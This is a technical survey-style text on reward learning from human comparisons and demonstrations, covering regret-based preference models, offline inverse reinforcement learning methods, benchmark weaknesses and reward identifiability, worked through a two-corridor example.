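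Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people compare clips by summed reward. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash when the clip ends. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape carries a penalty, so the first clip has the higher summed reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

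They propose that people compare regret instead, as contrastive preference learning assumes:

regret(A) = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)], summing over the steps in A.

If outcomes are deterministic, a clip's regret equals the value of its starting state minus the sum of the rewards in the clip and the value of its final state. The car that escapes therefore gets credit for reaching safety. If outcomes are random, regret depends on the decision rather than on luck, so a person who judges by regret would prefer a clip of someone skipping a bad lottery to one of someone buying a ticket that happens to win.

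To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

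The regret model had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 on answers it hadn't seen, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin flip. This means it gave the recorded answers a typical probability of roughly 57%, against 54% for summed reward. It is still a weak predictor, partly because people could answer "same". Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed. This is more direct evidence for the regret model, because the summed-reward model can't explain it.

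The choice of model mattered most when there were few answers. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 answers or more, but the regret model did so more often with about 20 to 90. The researchers had also collected some of the clips specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them. But the participants had practised the task and knew its exact payments, and people who can't tell good decisions from bad ones may not judge by regret.

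A developer can also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested several ways of doing this with similar delivery tasks:

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's summed reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
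| Training people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| The same training, then a different game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changing the question | 9 | Significant | Not significant |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly towards summed reward, but asking which showed "better decision-making" had no clear effect. Showing people the numbers isn't practical because it requires already knowing the reward. Training and rewording are practical, but these groups were very small.

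In a different game, the regret model fitted untrained people's answers better than the summed-reward model fitted the answers of people trained to use summed reward. This supports the idea that regret is closer than summed reward to what people do naturally. On the original task, training people to use summed reward made their answers fit that model better, but the rewards learned from those answers were poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor rewards to features of the reward that summed-reward comparisons leave undetermined.

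### Mistaking the advantage for the reward

Suppose the person in the two-corridor problem judges by regret, with β = 1. Going right at J has a regret of 1. Every other step has a regret of 0, because going left is the best choice and each corridor allows only one action. The two models then predict these answers:

| A | B | Prefers A, by summed reward | Prefers A, by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left trip | Right trip | 73% | 73% |
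| Leaving L | Leaving R | 88% | 50% |
| Going left at J | Going right at J | 27% | 73% |

A learner that sees the regret-based answers but assumes summed reward recovers the wrong numbers:

| Step | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Going left at J | 0 | 0 |
| Going right at J | 1 | −1 |
| Leaving L | 2 | 0 |
| Leaving R | 0 | 0 |

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens in general when people's preferences reflect regret but the learner assumes they reflect summed reward. The learner recovers the optimal advantage, which is regret with the sign reversed, and treats it as the reward.

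An agent trained on these numbers still goes left. No action has an advantage above 0, and the best action in each state has exactly 0, so always taking the best action gives the highest possible return, which is 0. The agent may even learn faster, because each step's reward shows whether that step was a mistake. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why the summed-reward assumption works so well in practice. But like AIRL's f, the recovered numbers stop working as a reward once the builder swaps the corridors.

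Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined, which can cause problems even without a swap. Suppose the agent can also wait at J, and each turn of waiting has a reward and an advantage of −0.1. If the learned reward is 0.5 too high everywhere, each turn of waiting gets 0.4 and the agent waits forever. Knox and colleagues suggest including clips that continue after the task has ended and fixing the reward at 0 for those extra steps. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

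When a person compares two single answers from a language model, summed reward and regret predict the same preference, because both answers start from the same prompt and end the task. In a longer conversation, the predictions can differ. Developers usually train the model to maximise the score of its next answer, as if the rest of the conversation didn't matter. Knox and colleagues point out that this makes sense if the score is an advantage, because a person who judges by regret has already considered where each answer leads.

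### Annotators who disagree

Both comparison models describe one person, but developers usually fit one reward model to answers from many. If 73% of answers favour the left trip, everyone could prefer it with β = 1 and choose the other by mistake 27% of the time, or 73 people in 100 could always prefer the left trip and the other 27 always prefer the right trip. The fitted reward is the same in both cases, with a gap of 0.99 between the trips, although nobody in the second case has that reward.

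Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, when there are more than two answers, a flexible Bradley–Terry reward ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random other answer in the sample. Suppose 55 annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 55% of the time, so its score is 55%. B beats A only 45% of the time but always beats C, so its score is 72.5%. The reward model therefore puts B first, although most annotators prefer A. The Borda count favours answers that few people strongly object to, which may be sensible compromises or just bland.

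Small decisions about the data can change the winner. Some developers first reduce the annotators' judgments on each pair to a majority vote, which in this example puts A first. The Borda count also depends on which answers are in the sample. If the sample contained nine paraphrases of A, each would score 51% and B would score 50.5%, so A would win even though no annotator had changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to near-duplicates, but it requires deciding when two answers count as nearly the same.

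The fitted reward doesn't measure average benefit either. Suppose the left trip is better by 5 for 73 people in 100, and the right trip is better by 20 for the other 27. If everyone has β = 1, about 73% of answers favour the left trip, so its fitted reward is higher by about 1. On average, though, the right trip is better by 1.75. More annotators wouldn't reveal this, because people with a strong preference and people with a very strong one answer comparisons in almost the same way.

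Even if each annotator is consistent, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A, and no single reward can fit all three preferences. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem by training a policy directly on the comparisons. The goal is a policy whose answers people prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time.

Asking each annotator more than one question can also help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to recover the mixture of opinions in the population. With only one comparison each, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences.

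## How can a reward be learned from a fixed dataset?

An offline learner, such as one with only a hospital's log of past treatments, can't try an action to find out where it leads, so it has to estimate the transition function from the log. It also can't collect feedback on situations missing from the log, so any reward it assigns to them is a guess.

These guesses are dangerous because the agent looks for the highest score. Suppose junction J in the two-corridor problem has a third action, "across", that never appears in the log and ends the trip with a return of −10. A reward model trained on comparisons of the logged trips correctly scores the left trip at 2 and the right trip at 1, but happens to score "across" at +3. Nothing in the data contradicts this, so an agent trained on the model goes across every time and gets a return of −10.

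An agent with many options outside the log will usually find one that the model overrates. Suppose J had 20 unlogged actions, each with a true return of 0, and the model's errors on them were independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The highest of the 20 scores would average about 3.7, well above the 2 for going left.

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means giving low scores to actions that the data covers poorly. A penalty of 5 on unlogged actions lowers the score of "across" from 3 to −2, so the agent goes left again. The same penalty would have kept the agent away from "across" even if its true return had been +6. Pessimism gives up possible gains outside the log to protect against losses there, which is sensible in a hospital.

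Demonstrations are a little safer than comparisons here, because a missing action is evidence about its return. A demonstrator with β = 1 who knew that "across" returned 3 would take it 67% of the time. If the demonstrator never takes it in 100 trips, the learner can be 95% confident that its return is below about −1.2. But this works only if the demonstrator knew about the action, and it doesn't help with states that the demonstrator never visited.

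### Feasible rewards under partial coverage

For a demonstrator who always chooses the best action, the feasible reward set used to mean all rewards that make the demonstrator's policy optimal in every state. Finding this set requires knowing what the demonstrator would do in states they never visit, which a log doesn't record. If corridor R had two exits, for example, the log of a demonstrator who always goes left wouldn't show which exit they would choose. Lazzati instead counts a reward as feasible if the demonstrator's policy has the highest possible return from the starting state. As long as the environment stays the same, an agent that acts optimally for such a reward never reaches the unvisited states either.

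Even this set depends on where unlogged actions lead. Suppose "across" now leads into one of the two corridors, but the log doesn't show which. The other rewards are the true ones, so going left returns 2:

| Reward for going across | Return if it leads to R | Return if it leads to L | Is the reward function feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | Yes, wherever "across" leads |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Only if "across" leads to R |
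| 3 | 3 | 5 | No |

Since the learner can't find the feasible set, Lazzati proposes looking for an inner and an outer set instead. The inner set contains rewards that are feasible wherever the unlogged actions lead, such as the one in the top row. The outer set also contains rewards that are feasible for only some destinations, such as the one in the middle row.

With a limited log, the learner's estimates may be wrong even for actions that appear in the log. The PIRLO algorithm accounts for this by treating its estimates pessimistically. It produces an inner and an outer set of rewards. With high probability, every reward in the inner set is feasible, and the outer set contains every feasible reward. PIRLO needs more data than a version without this guarantee.

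The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, as Lazzati notes, a reward of 0 for the demonstrator's actions and −1 for all others always makes the demonstrator optimal. An agent trained on this reward copies the demonstrator, so it would still go left after the builder swapped the corridors. The learner still needs a way to choose among the feasible rewards. It also benefits from a second log by somebody who explores more, because the trips of a demonstrator who never varies contain no data on what other actions do. Lazzati proves a negative result for logs that contain only such trips.

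### A conservative model of the world

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, look for a single reward. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a model of the transitions, called a world model, to all recorded steps, including those by people who aren't experts.
2. Compute a penalty U(s, a), which is more negative where the world model is less certain. In practice, this usually means training several models and measuring how much they disagree.
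3. Improve the policy inside the world model, using r(s, a) + U(s, a) as the reward, plus an entropy bonus.
4. Adjust r to make the expert's recorded actions more probable under that policy, and return to step 3.

The world model may be badly wrong in most places without harming the fit. The algorithm maximises an approximation to the likelihood of the expert's actions, and Zeng and colleagues prove that the error in this approximation is at most

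γC / (1 − γ) × average error in the transition probabilities,

where C is a constant and the average is over the states and actions that the expert visits. The log therefore needs to cover only what the expert does. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many recorded steps.

This result is about how well the reward explains the expert's actions, and a reward can explain them well and still be wrong. The penalty can distort the reward because the method in effect assumes that the expert also avoided whatever the log covers poorly. Suppose the penalty for going right at J is 0.5. A 73–27 split requires a total gap of 0.99 between the trips, so the method attributes only the remaining 0.49 to the reward. The distortion is small if the log covers the expert's actions well, because the penalties on those actions are then small.

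In tests on simulated robots, the method beat earlier offline IRL and imitation methods by a wide margin, especially with few demonstrations. Kang criticises it as Hotz and Miller's two-step method with a neural network for the reward, and considers the penalty its only substantive addition. He also objects that it has to solve a planning problem inside another optimisation. This objection is only partly fair, since the algorithm takes one policy step between reward updates. But the method does still need an accurate transition function, as Hotz and Miller's does.

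### Classification, then regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does without a world model and divides the work into tasks that standard software can handle:

1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, u(s, a) = log π(a | s).
2. Choose a reference policy μ and specify its average reward g(s) in each state, which normalises the reward.
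3. Solve Q(s, a) = u(s, a) − g(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Σ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′), summing over next states and next actions.
4. Compute r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(b | s) Q(s, b) + g(s), summing over actions b.

The equation in step 3 is linear, and the learner can solve it by repeated regression. It trains a network to predict the right-hand side from s and a, puts the predictions back into the equation, and trains again.

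In the two-corridor problem, suppose the learner knows every payment except the one for going left, and μ always goes right at J. Each corridor allows only one action, so u is 0 there, and step 3 gives Q(L, leave) = −2 and Q(R, leave) = 0. (These are not ordinary returns, because log-probabilities have taken the place of rewards.) At the junction,

Q(J, left) = −0.31 − 1 − 2 = −3.31
Q(J, right) = −1.31 − 1 + 0 = −2.31.

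Step 4 gives a reward of −3.31 + 2.31 + 1 = 0 for going left, which is correct.

Hotz and Miller's method gives the same answer here, but the new method is more useful in larger problems. DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network version, needs an action that appears often in the log and has a known reward. The new method can use an average over several actions instead. In experiments, it stayed accurate as the number of actions grew, while DeepPQR became less accurate.

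Rare actions are still a problem. If a classifier gives a probability of one in a thousand to an action that the demonstrator takes one time in a million, the error is only 0.1 percentage points in the probability but 6.9 in its logarithm. The theory avoids this by assuming that the log-probabilities are bounded.

Step 1 is enough to compare policies in the same environment. The paper proves that using log π(a | s), the same quantity as AIRL's f, as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. The remaining steps matter if the transitions or the discount factor will change, or if someone wants to interpret the reward.

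### The problem with one outcome per action

Another approach is to adjust Q directly until it satisfies the soft Bellman equation on the log. The equation needs the average of V(s′) over all possible next states, but each record contains just one. An obvious substitute is to minimise the squared temporal-difference error,

(r(s, a) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²,

with the recorded next state in place of the average. Kang proves that the expected value of this quantity is

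(the error in the soft Bellman equation)² + γ² × the variance of V(s′).

The variance term doesn't shrink as the log grows. It also depends on Q, so the learner can reduce it by making the values of different next states too similar.

Suppose the floor at J is slippery, and going left leads to L 90% of the time and to R 10% of the time. Suppose also that every trip goes left and the learner knows all the rewards. The correct values of corridors L and R are 2 and 0, which give an average squared error of 0.36 at the junction and none in the corridors. Minimising the total error over all steps instead gives values of 1.9 and 0.9, which halve the total to 0.18. The value of going left is still correct at 1.8, but the gap between the corridors is half what it should be, and more trips wouldn't correct it.

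If the log had two independent outcomes for the same state and action, the learner could multiply their errors instead of squaring one of them, which would remove the variance. But in a log with continuous states, the same state almost never occurs twice.

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) introduced an algorithm called GLADIUS that estimates the variance and subtracts it. A second network, ζ(s, a), learns to predict V(s′). The average squared error of the best possible predictions equals the variance, so the algorithm alternates between two updates:

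1. Adjust ζ to minimise (V(s′) − ζ(s, a))² over the log.
2. Adjust Q to minimise −log π(a | s), where π is the softmax of Q. For actions whose reward is known, also add (r(s, a) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s, a))².

On the slippery floor, the best prediction for going left is ζ = 1.8, so the correction subtracts 0.36 and the true values have zero error again. One action with a known reward in each state fixes the level of Q, as in the economists' two-step method. The learner can then compute every other reward in the log as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a) without a world model.

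GLADIUS recovers rewards only for states and actions that the log covers. Kang, who helped develop it, proves that it converges under conditions he can verify for suitable linear models and very wide neural networks. The previous method, which repeats regressions, avoids the variance problem differently. It takes the values of the next states from the previous round, so they stay fixed while the learner fits the new Q.

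### Choosing comparisons from a log

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ask people to compare segments from an existing log, so nobody has to run a robot to produce new ones. Their method, OPRL, trains several reward models and asks people about the pairs on which the models disagree most, as Christiano and colleagues' system did. If a fraction p of the models rank the first segment higher, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is highest when the models are split evenly. After the last question, OPRL uses the learned reward to score every step in the log and trains a policy on the scored log.

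In a small maze, about ten answers on pairs chosen by disagreement gave a score of 93.5, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. Pairs chosen at random gave 78.2. A computer supplied the answers in these tests. In Shin and colleagues' results, choosing by disagreement beat random choice on four of their five main tasks, though they conclude that it did so on all five. On the fifth, directing motorway traffic, random pairs scored 110 and pairs chosen by disagreement scored 89.

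The log needs to cover the individual steps of a good policy, but it doesn't have to contain the whole desired behaviour, because the learner can join pieces from different recordings. From 1,000 recordings of a cart moving randomly with a pole attached, OPRL learned to balance the pole for 111 steps out of 200, compared with 23 in the recordings. With different answers, it learned from the same recordings to swing the pole anticlockwise for 190 steps, up from 72. In a small study, all six participants taught an agent to circle a maze, although the log contained only trips between random points.

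### Benchmarks that reveal little about rewards

Researchers often test offline methods on D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated tasks. Shin and colleagues checked whether the reward makes any difference on these tasks. They replaced every reward in a log with zero or with the log's average reward, and then trained policies as usual. For one of the algorithms they tried, some of the results were:

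| Log | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Running cheetah, medium skill | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Running cheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |

On the expert log, meaningless rewards led to slightly better performance than the true reward. Offline algorithms tend to stay close to the logged actions, and with zero rewards this algorithm reduces to behaviour cloning, which works well if the log contains good behaviour. A high score on such a task is therefore very weak evidence that the learned reward is good. The reward mattered much more for the mazes, where the log contains trips to many different places and the agent has to reach a particular one.

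Performance fell by at least 20% with meaningless rewards on only 5 of the 17 tasks. Shin and colleagues used that threshold to choose their main tests. One of the five, a kitchen task, is a doubtful choice because its score, to one decimal place, was 0.3 with both the true reward and zero reward.

This also makes Zeng and colleagues' results harder to interpret, because they used D4RL logs too. Their algorithm is different and might depend more on the reward, but a high score alone wouldn't show that it does.

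Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid D4RL for this reason and use simulated robot-arm tasks. They combine 100 or 200 comparisons with a single demonstration. Rewards learned from comparisons tend to be nearly flat within a segment, so their method gives each step a weight according to its distance d from the most similar step in the demonstration:

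weight of step t = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σ exp(−dₖ/τ), summing over the steps k in the segment.

The Bradley–Terry model then compares weighted sums of rewards, and a smaller τ concentrates the weight on the steps most like the demonstration. With 100 comparisons, the method had the highest success rate on six of eight tasks. It succeeded at closing a box 47% of the time, compared with 17% for the next-best method. However, the method could give little weight to a decisive mistake. If somebody rejects a clip because the agent goes across, that step may be the least like anything in the demonstration and so get the smallest weight.

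### How many comparisons does a pessimistic learner need?

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove guarantees for learning from comparisons of whole trajectories. They measure coverage by

C = the largest value of (frequency under the best policy / frequency in the log),

over all states and actions at each step. In the two-corridor problem, the best policy always goes left. If 73% of logged trips go left, C is 1/0.73, or about 1.4. It would be 100 if only 1% of trips went left, and infinite if none did. The missing "across" doesn't affect C, because the best policy never takes it.

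Their algorithm, OPAC, can ignore such gaps because it is pessimistic. It repeats two steps:

1. Among the reward and value functions that fit the comparisons and the logged transitions well, choose those that make the current policy look worst relative to the logged behaviour.
2. Shift the policy towards the actions with the highest values.

If the current policy often goes across, many scores for "across" fit the data equally well. The first step picks a low one, and the second moves the policy away from going across. These steps replace the fixed penalty of 5 in the earlier example. When checking the fit to the transitions, OPAC also corrects for the variance of the next state, as GLADIUS does.

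For n comparisons of trajectories with H steps each, and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the regret is at most about

constant × H² √(C/n).

This bound assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the networks can represent the true reward and the values well enough. If the trajectories are twice as long, the bound requires 16 times as many comparisons for the same regret. The largest possible return also doubles, so keeping the regret at the same fraction of that return requires only four times as many comparisons.

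Ren and Xie also study logs with a numerical score for each trajectory. With good coverage, the number of trajectories needed for a regret of ε grows as H⁴/ε², and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. When the log contains a reward for every step, the corresponding lower bound is H³/ε², so having only one score per trajectory can require up to H times as much data. They don't give a matching lower bound for comparisons.

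The constant in the guarantee for comparisons depends on how people answer over the whole range of returns, and could be large for long trajectories. With β = 1 and a return gap of 10, a person picks the worse trajectory only about once in 22,000 answers, so it is hard to estimate the size of the gap from the answers.

Good coverage is not always enough. Suppose a task counts as a success only if every step succeeds, and the log records only whether the whole attempt succeeded. Ren and Xie prove that the number of trajectories needed can double with each extra step, even when C is at most 2 and every action has a deterministic outcome. With 20 steps, bringing the expected regret below an eighth can take more than 260,000 trajectories. The log may include every correct step many times, but almost no attempt gets them all right, so almost every attempt is labelled a failure.

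### Asking fewer questions

OPRL can waste questions on parts of the task that a good policy never visits. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose questions that help identify the best policy. Their method trains several reward models and a value function for each, then looks for the two logged trajectories A and B, and the two value functions V₁ and V₂, that maximise

|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|.

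Suppose one value function gives the left and right trips 2 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 2. The first values left 1 higher than right and the second values it 1 lower, so the result is 2 and the question is worth asking. If the second gave them 4 and 3, the result would be 0, because both functions would value left 1 higher.

OPRIDE also guards against overrated actions by using a smaller discount factor where its value functions disagree most. This lowers the value of an uncertain action if the estimated later rewards are positive, as they are in the paper's theory, but would raise that value if they were negative.

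OPRIDE averaged 65 on ten robot-arm tasks with only ten answers per task, compared with 57 for the next-best method and 30 for OPRL. Choosing better questions made a large difference. On inserting a peg, OPRIDE's score fell from 79 to 10 when OPRL's disagreement rule chose the questions instead.

Yang and colleagues also trained agents with a reward of zero everywhere. Four of the tasks allow a comparison with both methods:

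| Task | Zero reward | OPRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| Push with a wall | 81.9 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 34.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 78.5 |

On three of these tasks, the reward OPRL learned from ten answers did much worse than zero reward. OPRIDE always did better than zero reward, but only by a tiny amount on the first task.

The error bound has one term that shrinks with the number of logged trajectories and another that shrinks with the number of answers, so having more of one can't make up for having too few of the other. A large log can still make each answer more useful, because the learner has already used it to model how the environment behaves.

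The method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, by a different Yang and colleagues, uses the log this way, learning from unlabelled recordings before it uses any comparisons. After this first stage, choosing a goal is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck at a poor local solution. The chosen goal may still be bad if the comparisons don't cover the task well. The first stage also prepares for general goals, which may be unlike the one people want, so the method fine-tunes afterwards.

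### Linear programming for both kinds of data

Most of these methods assume softmax choice or the Bradley–Terry model. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, avoid assuming a particular formula for people's choices. They estimate a feasible reward set from the optimality conditions of a linear programme. In the standard linear programme for an MDP, these conditions say that a reward r makes the demonstrator optimal if there are values V such that

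V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every action,

with equality for the actions that the demonstrator takes. Everything here is linear in r and V, and a comparison fits into the same programme as another linear inequality, which requires the preferred segment to have at least as much total reward as the other.

Suppose every logged trip goes left, and a person prefers leaving L to leaving R and going right to going left at J. The learner then has three inequalities:

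r(J, left) + r(L, leave) ≥ r(J, right) + r(R, leave)
r(L, leave) ≥ r(R, leave)
r(J, right) ≥ r(J, left).

Adding the last two shows that going right is at least as good as going left once the builder has swapped the corridors. The demonstrations alone could not have shown this, and deriving it didn't require knowing how large any of the rewards were.

As with Ng and Russell's programme, the learner must require some margin to rule out the zero reward and tolerate small violations if people make mistakes. The learner can't write down the inequality for "across" because the log doesn't record where that action leads.

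Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee for limited data, and give examples and experiments in which their framework can do better than maximum likelihood. It is most attractive when researchers doubt that people's choices follow the softmax formula. If the choices do follow it, the framework loses information about preference strength, which maximum likelihood uses to distinguish an 88% preference from a 73% one.

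## When do the data settle which reward is the right one?

More data makes an estimated reward more precise, but some rewards lead to the same behaviour, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Identifiability is how far perfect data of a given kind would narrow down the reward. To study it, we assume that the learner has unlimited data and knows the transition function, the discount factor, β and the right behavioural model. Only another kind of data or a further assumption can remove any uncertainty that remains. Real people don't follow these models exactly, which makes the reward even harder to identify.

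### Potential shaping

Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for the end state. Potential shaping adds the change in potential to each step's reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s), summing over next states.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. It doesn't change a softmax policy either, and Kang's proof takes only a few lines. Let Q and V be the soft values under r, and try Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) as the solution for r̃. Lowering every action's value by Φ(s) also lowers the logarithm of the sum of exponentials by Φ(s), so Ṽ(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for r̃ is then

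r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) (V(s′) − Φ(s′)) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The potentials of the next states cancel, so Q̃ is the equation's only solution. Within a state, Q̃ and Q differ by the same amount for every action. Softmax choice depends only on the differences between the actions' values, so Q̃ and Q give the same policy.

In the two-corridor problem, let the potentials be 2 at J, 2 at L and 0 at R:

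| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Going left at J | 0 | 0 + 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Going right at J | 1 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 |
| Leaving L | 2 | 2 + 0 − 2 = 0 |
| Leaving R | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

Both trips now return 2 less than before, so a demonstrator with β = 1 still goes left 73% of the time. These potentials are the values V(s) of a perfect agent, so the shaped rewards equal the advantages that a learner recovered earlier by mistaking regret for summed reward.

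Now the builder swaps the corridors, which makes the true returns 0 for going left and 3 for going right. Under the shaped reward, going left returns 0 and going right returns −1. An agent trained on the shaped reward therefore goes left and gets a true return of 0 instead of 3 on every trip, even though that reward explained the demonstrations perfectly.

The trouble is that r̃ still contains the potentials of the places where each action used to lead. After the change, the agent overvalues an action by

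γ × (average potential of its old next states − average potential of its new ones).

Going left used to lead to a potential of 2 and now leads to 0, so the agent overvalues it by 2. It undervalues going right by 2. The combined error of 4 is larger than the true difference of 3.

After some changes, both rewards still predict the same behaviour. If the builder leaves the corridors alone but charges a toll of 2 at the left door, going right becomes better by 1 under both rewards. The same proof applies because the toll changes the rewards by a known amount and does not change the transitions. Rawat and Rust cite work by economists on which predictions are safe in this way.

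### The only ambiguity that a softmax demonstrator leaves

For softmax choice with β = 1, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The demonstrations determine the first term, so two rewards with the same policy can differ only through V. They differ by potential shaping, where the potential is the difference between their value functions. With one environment and one softmax demonstrator, potential shaping is therefore the only ambiguity in a reward that depends on the state and action.

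Magnac and Thesmar proved this for the economists' model in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved it for maximum causal entropy demonstrators. They also showed that, for a given policy, V can be any function, and each choice of V gives exactly one reward.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns, one for each state. The two-corridor problem has four rewards, and the policy gives one number, the share of trips that go left. The three remaining unknowns are the potentials of J, L and R.

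Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to infinite state and action spaces. They also allow for states that the demonstrator never reaches, where the reward can be anything. If the learner doesn't know β, the scale of the reward is also undetermined.

### Perfect demonstrators and comparisons

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the policy of a demonstrator who never makes mistakes shows which action is best but not how much better it is. In the two-corridor problem, a softmax demonstrator's choices fix the gap between the trips at 1, whereas a perfect demonstrator's choices show only that the left trip is better, so the gap could be 0.001 or 1,000.

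*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes exactly which changes to a reward keep the same optimal policies. One can choose any new value function ψ, and then any rewards for which

average of (r(s, a) + γψ(s′)) ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and strict inequality for all the others. This includes every potential shaping, but it also allows each inferior action to become worse or better by its own separate amount, as long as it stays inferior. It is odd that mistakes should make a demonstrator more informative. The explanation is that softmax choice assumes a precise relationship between the frequency of a mistake and its cost, and the extra information is only as good as that assumption.

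Comparisons can narrow down the reward further than either kind of demonstration. If people judge by summed reward and compare single steps from different states, a connected set of such comparisons determines every reward up to one shared constant. In the example, 88% of answers should favour leaving L over leaving R under the true reward, compared with 50% under the shaped reward, so a few dozen answers would distinguish the two.

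But this advantage disappears if people judge by regret, because shaping leaves every action's regret unchanged.

### Knowing one reward in every state

Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. Shaping would have to leave these known rewards unchanged, which means that in every state

Φ(s) = γ × average Φ(s′) after the anchor action.

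At the state whose potential is furthest from zero, the right-hand side can be at most γ times as far from zero as that potential. If γ is below 1, the potential must therefore be 0, and so must all the others. This rules out any shaping, so the demonstrations determine every remaining reward. This result is Magnac and Thesmar's identification theorem, and both Hotz and Miller's two-step method and GLADIUS rely on it.

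Kang calls the assumption a normalisation, because it doesn't restrict which policies the model can explain. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because wrong anchors can lead to wrong predictions. Kang is right about the fit, but Rawat and Rust's warning matters to anyone who wants to use the reward in a new environment. Suppose an economist knows that going right has a reward of 1 but wrongly assumes that both corridors have a reward of 0. The 73–27 split then implies a reward of 2 for going left. These rewards fit the records perfectly, but after the swap they predict that going left is better by 1, when it is actually worse by 3.

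The assumption is safer for some anchors than for others. The bus company can look up the price of a new engine, but setting the reward for quitting a story to zero in every state is harder to justify, because a reader's alternatives may be more attractive on some evenings than on others.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

AIRL, the adversarial method that splits its score into a reward g and a potential h, assumes instead that the true reward depends only on the state. This rules out most potentials, because shaping with them would make the reward depend on the action. The exceptions are potentials for which, in each state, every action leads to the same average potential.

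When actions have certain outcomes, any two states that can follow the same state must therefore have equal potentials. Draw a link between each such pair. If the links connect all the states, the potential is the same everywhere, and shaping can only add a constant to the reward. Kang turns this into a theorem about AIRL, with the following conditions:

- The true reward and g both depend only on the state.
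- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The links connect all states, and every state can follow some other state or itself.
- Training has converged exactly, so that f equals the demonstrator's advantage.

Under these conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant. Kang also shows why each condition is needed. If g can depend on the action, any potential fits. If the links form several separate groups, each group can have its own constant. If training stops early, f reflects the current policy and classifier, so it is not an exact advantage that can be split.

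Random outcomes cause two problems. First, AIRL's formula uses the potential of the state that came next, whereas the advantage depends on an average over possible next states, so the two may not match. A later variant of AIRL fixes this by estimating the average from a model of the transitions. Second, the ambiguity can remain even with that fix. Suppose one action leads to state M and another leads to H or K with equal probability. Potentials of 1 at M, 2 at H and 0 at K give both actions the same average, so the restriction doesn't rule out this shaping. To rule it out, the environment's transitions must vary enough that only constant potentials give all actions equal averages.

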